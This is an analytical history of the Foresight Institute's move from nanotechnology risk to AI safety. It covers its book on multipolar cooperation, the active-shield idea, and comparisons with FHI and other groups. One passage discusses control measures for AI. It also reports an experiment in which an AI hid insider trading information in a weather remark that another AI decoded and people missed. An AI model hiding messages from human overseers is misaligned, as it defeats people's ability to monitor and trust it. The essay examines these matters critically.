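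The authors start from the fact that people want different things and will not agree on one plan for the future. Future minds may disagree even more. The authors therefore look for rules that people with different goals could all accept, and argue that it is a mistake to look for the right goal and organise the world around it.

The basic rule is voluntary cooperation, which the Foresight Institute's *Skim the Manual*, an early chapter, explains with two players, Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice has a plan that would be worth 10 to her but leave Bob 3 worse off. The total gain is 7, but Bob still has a reason to fight the plan. If Alice pays him 4, she gains 6 and he gains 1, so both can agree. *Skim the Manual* favors consent over adding up gains because there may be no meaningful way to compare how much two very different minds benefit. Consent requires only that each prefer the deal to no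 deal.

If Alice goes ahead without paying, Bob may try to stop her by force. Alice can foresee this, so she has a reason to strike first, and Bob can see that too. The authors call this a Hobbesian trap. A reputation for respecting refusals helps both players avoid it. The rule can also last because each player expects the other to follow it, just as a river often becomes a border because each side expects the other to settle on it. Someone who would profit from breaking the rule today may still want to keep it, because others could break it tomorrow.

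Many good deals never happen because the parties can't trust each other. In one of the book's examples, Bob wants to buy a gourd from an anonymous seller for 10 shekels, but the seller could take the money and disappear. A program could hold the payment and release it on proof of delivery. The authors want many more tools like this, for large groups as well as pairs.

They think that civilisation tends to grow towards outcomes that benefit people without harming others, as plants grow towards light. Nobody directs this growth. It continues only if nobody becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else's refusals, so they want a multipolar world. They cite the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, under which states could act together against one that broke the peace. This arrangement lasted a long time, though they admit it eventually collapsed.

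### Two traps

Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, the chapter that discusses the active shield, describes two ways this world could end. In the first, weapons become so cheap that a few people can kill everyone. In the second, governments create a central power strong enough to prevent this, but that power becomes corrupt, falls into the wrong hands, or destroys itself and everyone else.

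As a middle course between the two, the book proposes a "multipolar active shield". Sensors would watch for dangerous activity but keep their data encrypted, like a sniffer dog that reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a bag. Robots would stop any attack. Many parties would own parts of the system, and each part would watch the others as well as the outside world, so that the rest could overpower any part that went wrong. The idea clearly came from nanotechnology, since the book compares these machines to white blood cells fighting "dangerous replicators".

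The authors acknowledge several problems with the shield. It would be hard to prove that a sensor is not secretly leaking its data, because encryption is meant to hide that data. Countries would also have to switch on the shield together. A country that could do so first might dominate the others, and they might attack to prevent it. The authors have no simple answer to this, and admit to a "great fear" that the shield would itself amount to a permanent military takeover.

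### AI systems as new players

In the chapter on AI, the authors apply the same reasoning to machines. If an AI can get what it wants only through deals that others are free to refuse, people do not need to know whether it shares their values. An AI that wants more resources will have to offer something in return. The authors quote Drexler's remark from *Engines of Creation* that "AI systems can control AI systems", and they use his services proposal to argue that many specialized AIs could leave little demand for one dominant AI.

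People would also need ways to make an AI do what they ask. The paper lists six: choosing the AI carefully, inspecting how it works, limiting what it can access, explaining the request well, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. Each method can make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, limiting an adviser's access does not help if the adviser profits from giving bad advice, so its owner must also look at its incentives.

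The chapter's argument has two serious weaknesses. First, a deal protects people only if they understand it, and the chapter describes an experiment in which an AI concealed insider information about Microsoft in a remark about the weather. Another AI understood the message, but people did not. Second, an AI that can deceive people this well could persuade them to accept terms that harm them.

The other weakness is economic. The paper correctly points out that a party who is worse at everything can still gain from trade by specialising, but this doesn't determine how much that party will earn. If an AI that costs $1 an hour to run can write 100 reports in that time, and a person can write two, nobody would pay the person more than two cents an hour.

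Peterson and colleagues had accepted in 2017 that human skills might lose nearly all their economic value. Their answer was another idea from *Engines of Creation*, "Inheritance Day", on which every living person would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. People could then live off their property instead of their labour. They would still need something to enforce their claims against much more capable machines, and Drexler had assumed that active shields would do this.

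Readers outside the institute were sceptical. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post mostly responding to the book, called it very optimistic about AI systems cooperating. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a later analysis of whether defensive AI could stop a hostile one, found a basic asymmetry because the defenders have to obey the law.

In a simplified online edition of *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) wrote that the book gives context for the institute's AI grants. She also thanked Gernot Heiser, whose work on secure operating systems the institute has funded, for a seminar that helped shape the book. When the Foresight Institute launched the grants, it asked for multipolar scenarios that "avoid collusion and foster positive sum dynamics". Defence by many parties is therefore the idea that most clearly carried over from nanotechnology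 to AI.

### Rules without a ban

The preference for voluntary rules over bans also carried over, though in a less definite form. Like the guidelines, *Gaming the Future* cites recombinant DNA as a precedent. It praises the biologists who met at Asilomar for voluntarily halting experiments. Peterson and Miller contributed to both texts.

But the guidelines and Foresight Institute's book differ on how many violators can be tolerated. The guidelines held that a ban could fail, possibly disastrously, if 0.01% of developers, or one in 10,000, evaded it. The book suggests that if 99% of people keep to voluntary controls, the rest of civilisation can deal with the 1%, or 100 in 10,000, who do not.

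Both claims can be true only if a ban would deprive law-abiding people of their defences, as Freitas and Merkle argued about nanotechnology. Without a working active shield, a hundred violators are clearly worse than one, especially if a few people will be able to kill everyone, as the authors expect.

For AI, the book favours "regulatory markets", an idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In the book's version, the parties involved would agree on standards and hold one another to them, and developers would share test results without revealing their models. This is close to the self-regulation the guidelines recommended. The 2017 paper also repeats the old premise that restraint cannot last, predicting that AGI would eventually arrive unless some disaster prevented it.

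Unlike the guidelines, the book does not contain a detailed case against banning the technology. It even says that a takeover by a single AI must not become a plausible possibility, because the prospect alone might start a war. The book proposes spreading power to prevent such a takeover, but someone with the same fear could just as easily conclude that the leading developers should stop.

### Who gets the tools

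Under the guidelines, only "responsible actors" could have the means of developing new molecular machines. This rule did not carry over to AI, where the institute's nodes are meant to give more people access to computing and AI tools.

Some people at the Foresight Institute had also hoped for open access to nanotechnology, so the institute did not simply reverse its position. Its blog post *Nanotechnology is decentralized control feasible* describes a world in which knowledge of molecular manufacturing is so widespread that an informed public can stand up to would-be tyrants. The post calls this, "sadly", the least likely of four worlds, but recommends looking for ways to make it work.

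The two policies respond to different dangers. If one person in a hundred million wanted to cause mass destruction, there would be about 80 such people among the world's eight billion. Restricting dangerous tools keeps most of those people from getting them, but it also concentrates the tools among whoever decides who is responsible enough to have them. *Gaming the Future* presents that concentration as at least as great a danger.

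Their solution combines wide access with the active shield, but only wide access is available now. The nodes themselves pose little risk, because the grants are modest and the institute chooses who receives them. As a global policy, though, decentralisation without the shield would lead directly into the first of the two traps.

The detailed rules did not carry over either. The institute appears never to have written guidelines for AI developers. It has published workshop reports, a book and criteria for its own grants, but nothing for AI like the scorecards or the list of safeguards in version 3.7. Duettmann's policy of working where others are not may explain this, since companies and other nonprofits were already writing principles for AI. No funding agency had adopted the institute's nanotechnology rules, which is unlikely to have encouraged another attempt.

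### The people who stayed

Half of the twelve people at the Monterey workshop in 1999 have some connection with the institute's later writing on AI:

| Person | Connection with the AI work |
| --- | --- |
| Christine Peterson | Co-author of the 2017 paper and of *Gaming the Future*; interim president since October 2026 |
| Mark Miller | Co-author of both; chaired workshops on AI and security |
| James Bennett | Commented on both; on the board at the founding and still a director |
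| Eric Drexler | Source of the active shield, AI services and Inheritance Day |
| Glenn Reynolds | Commented on the 2017 paper |
| Tanya Jones | Commented on the 2017 paper |

Miller is probably the most important link. He is chief scientist of Agoric and a senior fellow of the institute, according to the notes to Miller, Peterson and Duettman's *What's at Stake in the Game?*, an episode of the institute's podcast. Duettmann credits him with working out the main ideas of "Paretotopia" with Drexler, and these are recognisably the ideas of the two men's 1988 papers on agoric systems. The core of the institute's approach to AI therefore came less from its work on replicators than from a project on markets and computer security that predated the guidelines.

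Neil Jacobstein, the guidelines' main author, and Ralph Merkle, who helped revise them, are not among the people thanked in the 2017 paper or the book. Neither is Robert Freitas, who reviewed the guidelines and calculated how replicators might spread. Their absence is consistent with the institute having kept its thinking about markets, security and the balance of power but dropped most of the engineering rules for keeping a machine under control.

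## Does the institute's change show how the wider field changed?

One organisation can change for reasons that have little to do with its field. In April 2024 Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), one of the main academic centres for research on AI risk. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) traces the closure to the philosophy faculty that housed FHI, which froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Anders Sandberg worked at FHI and warns that his history is not unbiased, but even a hostile historian could hardly present the closure as a sign that interest in AI risk was collapsing. AI safety grants became the Foresight Institute's largest programme in 2024.

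Foresight's change would be good evidence about the wider field if Foresight had moved before other organisations, or if similar organisations had made the same move. The evidence would also be stronger if Foresight had chosen AI freely, but donors earmarked most of the money it now spends.

### Early to talk, late to act

| Year | Foresight Institute | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | Discusses "run-away AI" at its May gathering | Yudkowsky helps found the Singularity Institute in July |
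| 2005 | Starts work on its nanotechnology roadmap | Bostrom founds FHI |
| 2010 | Holds a conference on molecular manufacturing and AGI in January | FHI winds down its work on cognitive enhancement |
| 2011 | Has no AI safety programme | FHI holds its first conference on AI and hires a technical AI safety researcher |
| 2014 | Is still holding technical conferences on nanotechnology | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI |
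| 2015 | Hires Allison Duettmann | The Future of Life Institute makes its first AI grants |
| 2017 | Holds its first AGI workshop in August | FHI starts a programme on the governance of AI |
| 2023 | Opens its AI safety grants | FHI has less than a year left |

Foresight was early in discussing AI. Its members debated runaway AI two months before the Singularity Institute was founded, and its 2010 conference came a year before FHI's first conference on AI. But the 2010 conference presented AI mainly as an opportunity, and Foresight did not use it to start a safety programme.

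Foresight clearly took up AI safety work after other organizations had. It held its first AGI workshop 17 years after the Singularity Institute was founded and three years after *Superintelligence* was published. It opened its AI safety grants eight years after the Future of Life Institute's first round, in which researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute received $1.8 million.

FHI was ahead even in some areas that Foresight later chose because others were neglecting them. According to Sandberg, FHI held a workshop in 2016 on what blockchains and other new cryptographic methods might mean for AI. Foresight held its first workshop on cryptography, security and AI six years later. FHI also held a workshop on whole brain emulation in 2007 and published a roadmap the next year. Foresight and FHI held a sequel to that workshop in Oxford in 2023. Computer security is the exception, because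 Mark Miller had worked on it since the 1980s.

Foresight followed others into AI safety, so its change can show how far the concern had spread, but it is a poor guide to why the concern arose. FHI's history is more useful for that, and FHI did not come to AI from nanotechnology. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Its members had worried about AI for years without making it a core part of their research. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. By about 2010 FHI had concluded that cognitive enhancement was likely to matter less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes.

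The two best-known early centres of work on AI risk began with subjects other than nanotechnology, FHI with enhancement and the Singularity Institute with AI. Their founders had spoken at Foresight's gatherings and knew its worries about replicators well, so nanotechnology may have influenced how they thought about risk. Even so, a direct move from nanotechnology to AI describes Foresight much better than the other two organisations.

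### What happened to the other nanotechnology groups

In 2015 GiveWell listed three small nonprofits that worked explicitly on molecular manufacturing: Foresight, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. If concern about nanotechnology generally turned into concern about AI, the other two should also have moved toward AI.

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002. In its founding announcement, the centre hoped for a world in which people used the technology widely for good purposes and "effective administration" limited malicious uses (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003). The centre wanted to raise awareness of molecular manufacturing, study its consequences and help plan for its responsible use worldwide. It depended on small grants and donations.

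Its founders had plenty of contact with people who worried about AI. In August 2005 Treder set up a task force on the effects of nanotechnology whose members included Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, according to IEET's *Treder Forms Task Force to Study Societal Implications of Nanotech* (2005). Phoenix and Yudkowsky both spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Phoenix and Treder also wrote the nanotechnology chapter for a book on such risks that Bostrom co-edited.

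None of this seems to have led the centre to take up AI or any other new subject, and it apparently dwindled. Treder ran it for six years. By February 2010 he was managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and only an adviser to the centre, according to IEET's *Opening Remarks* (2010). Phoenix was still calling himself the centre's director of research in August 2014, but GiveWell could find no figures for its income or assets.

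Phoenix did change his mind about how people should develop nanotechnology. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) describes how he considered both a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project and gradual, public development by hobbyists and academics. He had come to think the public route was safer because it would be slower, have no military component and be less likely to give one country a dangerous lead. This view resembles Foresight's later preference for spreading AI tools among many owners, but Phoenix was still talking about molecular machines.

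The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing was in a worse financial position than Foresight. In 2013 it had $2,194 in revenue and $14,028 in assets, while Foresight had $814,135 in revenue.

A centre on nanotechnology and society at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) is a looser comparison. It studied subjects such as public attitudes and government policy, and replicators were never its main concern. It closed after 11 years, when its programme ended. UCSB's *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment* describes how the centre's three research groups each published a final synthesis before it closed.

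Foresight therefore looks like an exception among the groups that shared its old concern. It is also the easiest to find today, because it survived. Someone who looked only at surviving nanotechnology groups could easily conclude that such groups move into AI safety, when running out of money and people may have been more common. Three organisations are far too few to establish a rule, but they don't support the idea that Foresight was typical.

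### Drexler at Oxford

Eric Drexler made a similar change outside the institute he had founded. He joined FHI in 2011, the year it began to concentrate on AI. FHI wanted to know what future technologies might be able to do. One way to find out is "exploratory engineering", which uses known physics to work out what a machine could achieve before anyone can build it. Drexler had pioneered the method with his designs for molecular machines, so his skills were useful to FHI whether or not it cared much about nanotechnology.

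He still worked on nanotechnology there. His book *Radical Abundance* (2013) set out a new strategy for achieving molecular manufacturing. In May 2012 he discussed the limits of technological progress with Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch at an FHI seminar. His other subjects had little to do with nanotechnology or AI. With Sandberg and Toby Ord, he argued that people know so little about how often life and intelligence arise that the apparent absence of aliens should not surprise anyone.

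In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler said he had spent two years on a collection of documents about AI, which became his report on comprehensive AI services, so he began it around 2016, about a year before Foresight's first AGI workshop. He and Foresight turned to AI safety separately and at nearly the same time, which suggests that both were responding to something external, most likely rapid progress in AI. AI had become more urgent to Drexler, but his ideas about it went back to his conversations with Minsky, and he called the long delay in writing them up "decades of procrastination".

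### How a major funder saw nanotechnology in 2015

The Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, considered both nanotechnology and AI as possible causes of a global catastrophe. In June 2015 it published a "shallow" review of atomically precise manufacturing, for which its staff spent a fixed amount of time on the subject to help decide whether it deserved more. They chose the subject because surveys of catastrophic risks mentioned it and hardly any government or charity was paying attention to it.

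The review covered whether the technology was possible, when it might arrive, what harm it could do, who was working on it and what a donor could usefully fund. Nick Beckstead, who prepared it, relied heavily on interviews with five people and disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at FHI. The review gives Drexler's views a lot of space. GiveWell justified this by saying that Drexler had done a substantial share of the small amount of work in the field.

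The people interviewed generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle, but they disagreed about when it might come:

| Person | View of the timing |
| --- | --- |
| Eric Drexler | Possible within ten years of starting a well-funded and well-organised programme, though he did not expect one to achieve it in the next ten years |
| Chris Phoenix | A secret government project might take as little as ten years |
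| Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to the project | Serious risks extremely unlikely within ten years |
| Richard Jones, a physicist | Further away than Drexler and Phoenix thought, because much of the basic science was missing |
| Philip Moriarty, a physicist | Tiny objects built atom by atom in about 30 years, if things went well; advanced manufacturing extremely unlikely before then |

They agreed more closely about how much warning there would be. They thought someone who followed the field closely would be very unlikely to miss dangerous abilities approaching, unless a government developed the technology in secret. Phoenix thought a secret project could succeed without recruiting famous scientists, whose absence from the journals people might notice, but Marblestone thought observers would probably notice gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time. He also expected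 secrecy to slow the work, because early research depends on lucky discoveries that a central plan might rule out.

The review's main concern was weapons. Nanofactories might make new kinds of drones, or centrifuges for enriching uranium, much easier to produce. One country might attack another to stop it from getting the technology first. Grey goo ranked lower. Drexler and Phoenix both thought it was physically possible but expected other dangers to arrive sooner.

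A donor had four main options: help scientists agree on whether the technology was feasible, pay for policy research, fund development, or watch and wait. Each of the first three had a problem. Earlier attempts to settle whether the technology was feasible had failed. Drexler told the project that even the 2007 roadmap, which Foresight had worked so hard on, had "little visible impact". He thought policy research would be premature until more people believed in the technology. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, but the reviewers were not sure faster progress would be good.

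Watching took few resources and made sense if there would be plenty of warning. The review recommended no grant. It ended with ten open questions, including whether anyone could yet do anything useful to reduce the risks directly.

The project later became FHI's most important funder, giving it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, according to Sandberg. FHI could spend the money on more than AI, and it never spent a large part of the second grant because the faculty limited its hiring. Even so, each grant was larger than the roughly $1 million a year that Phoenix estimated in 2014 was spent worldwide on atomically precise manufacturing.

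### A danger without a research agenda

One of the interviews suggests why even a funder that took nanotechnology seriously might prefer AI. In January 2015 Drexler spoke to Beckstead and Dario Amodei, who was then a scientific adviser to the project and is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), record only Drexler's points, so they don't show what Amodei thought or whether the conversation influenced him.

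According to the notes, there was "no technical research agenda" for developing the technology safely, whereas AI had one. Drexler saw little need for one, since he still believed that nanofactories would be dangerous only if people deliberately used them to make dangerous products. He thought the best protection was to build nanofactories that could make only a narrow range of products, and ensure that nobody built any other kind. He considered this mainly a problem for institutions.

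The Foresight Guidelines had once contained something like a technical agenda: artificial vitamins, broadcast instructions and encrypted blueprints. But those safeguards were for free-living replicators, which Drexler no longer thought anyone needed to build. By 2015, a donor who wanted to pay scientists to make nanotechnology safer would have struggled to find a suitable project, whereas AI researchers were already proposing projects.

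Drexler also described how nanotechnology could make AI more powerful. He estimated conservatively that it could cut the energy needed for computing by a factor of about a million. Each tiny processor would use less than a millionth of a watt, so a billion of them would need less than a kilowatt. Anyone worried about AI therefore had a reason to follow nanotechnology too.

The review shows that a funder could consider both nanotechnology and AI dangerous and still give priority to AI because its danger seemed closer and there was work to pay for. The review does not compare the two technologies directly, so it cannot prove that the project reasoned this way.

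### "Now it's the other way around"

Drexler joked in his 2018 talk that nanotechnology and advanced AI had changed places: "Now it's the other way around." He described this as a shift in the "Overton window", the range of ideas people accept as respectable.

Drexler is a good witness to how audiences treated him, because he had been speaking about both subjects for more than 30 years. His remark is weaker evidence about the wider field. He gave no dates or cause, and he made the remark in passing at an effective altruism conference, where AI was already a respectable topic. He also had a personal reason to notice the decline of nanotechnology more than most people would.

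Other recollections support parts of it. Sandberg remembers that many of FHI's subjects once drew "sneers of derision", but he and Drexler were colleagues, so their memories are not fully independent. IEEE Spectrum's *The Shrinking Nanotechnology Blog Universe* reported that nanotechnology blogs were disappearing. It linked one blogger's farewell to the sidelining of Drexler's ideas in favour of materials science, but said the closures might mean nothing in particular.

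Phoenix's account suggests that nanotechnology's fall and AI's rise may have been separate developments, rather than one concern moving from an old subject to a new one. He said that scientists who worked on molecular manufacturing began to face career problems in the mid-1990s, partly because others doubted that it was possible. Later, he said, leaders of the nanotechnology industry opposed it because they feared the whole field would lose its funding if people discussed the dangers. If he is right, the subject was losing respectability about two decades before *Superintelligence*. For much of that time, working on either advanced AI or Drexler's nanotechnology was risky for a scientist's career.

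### Four explanations for the change

Foresight may have turned to AI because its beliefs about risk changed, it had new leaders, money was available, or its mission had always included AI.

Foresight's broad mission explains why the change was easy. The institute had discussed AI since its early years and could add a new programme without giving up its purpose. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, whose mission was tied to molecular manufacturing, apparently never made such a change, while FHI had a very broad mission and changed its main subject within a few years. But Foresight's broad mission cannot explain the timing, because it would have suited an AI safety programme in 1990 or 2005 as well as in 2017.

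Changes in leadership fit the dates better. Josh Hall, who had written on machine ethics, became president of Foresight in February 2009, and the conference on AGI took place 11 months later. Duettmann arrived in 2015, Julia Bossmann became president in 2016, and the AGI workshops began the next year. This is probably not all coincidence. Hall's presidency produced no lasting programme on AI safety, but Duettmann's work did. She had the advantage of arriving after *Superintelligence*, when there were many more researchers to invite and donors to ask. Peterson and Miller, who had been involved for decades, also worked on AI with her, so she did not impose the subject on a reluctant organisation.

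Money is a less convincing explanation for the first workshops. Foresight's revenue fell by almost four-fifths between 2013 and 2015, which might have encouraged it to look for a more popular subject, although one unusually large gift could account for the high figure in 2013. At the end of 2018, after two AGI workshops, it was asking donors for only $30,000 to hold more, which is too little to explain why it chose AI. The grant programme is different because it began with a donor's promise of about $1 million a year. Without that donation and the larger ones that followed, Foresight would probably still hold meetings on AI safety, but it could not have made AI its largest expense.

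The remaining explanation is that Foresight's beliefs changed. The belief that AGI might come soon explains the move far better than a reduced fear of runaway replicators. Foresight had played down that danger since 2004 but did not hold its first AGI workshop until 2017, so the reduced fear can help to explain why the guidelines faded, but not why AI safety replaced them so much later. Foresight also never decided that molecular manufacturing was impossible or unimportant, and it still funds the work. Duettmann gave the possibility that AGI would come soon as a reason for the 2017 workshop, and Foresight gave it again for the 2023 grants. Organisations usually offer flattering reasons for what they do, but this one matches the dates, and Drexler's separate turn to AI at about the same time makes it more credible.
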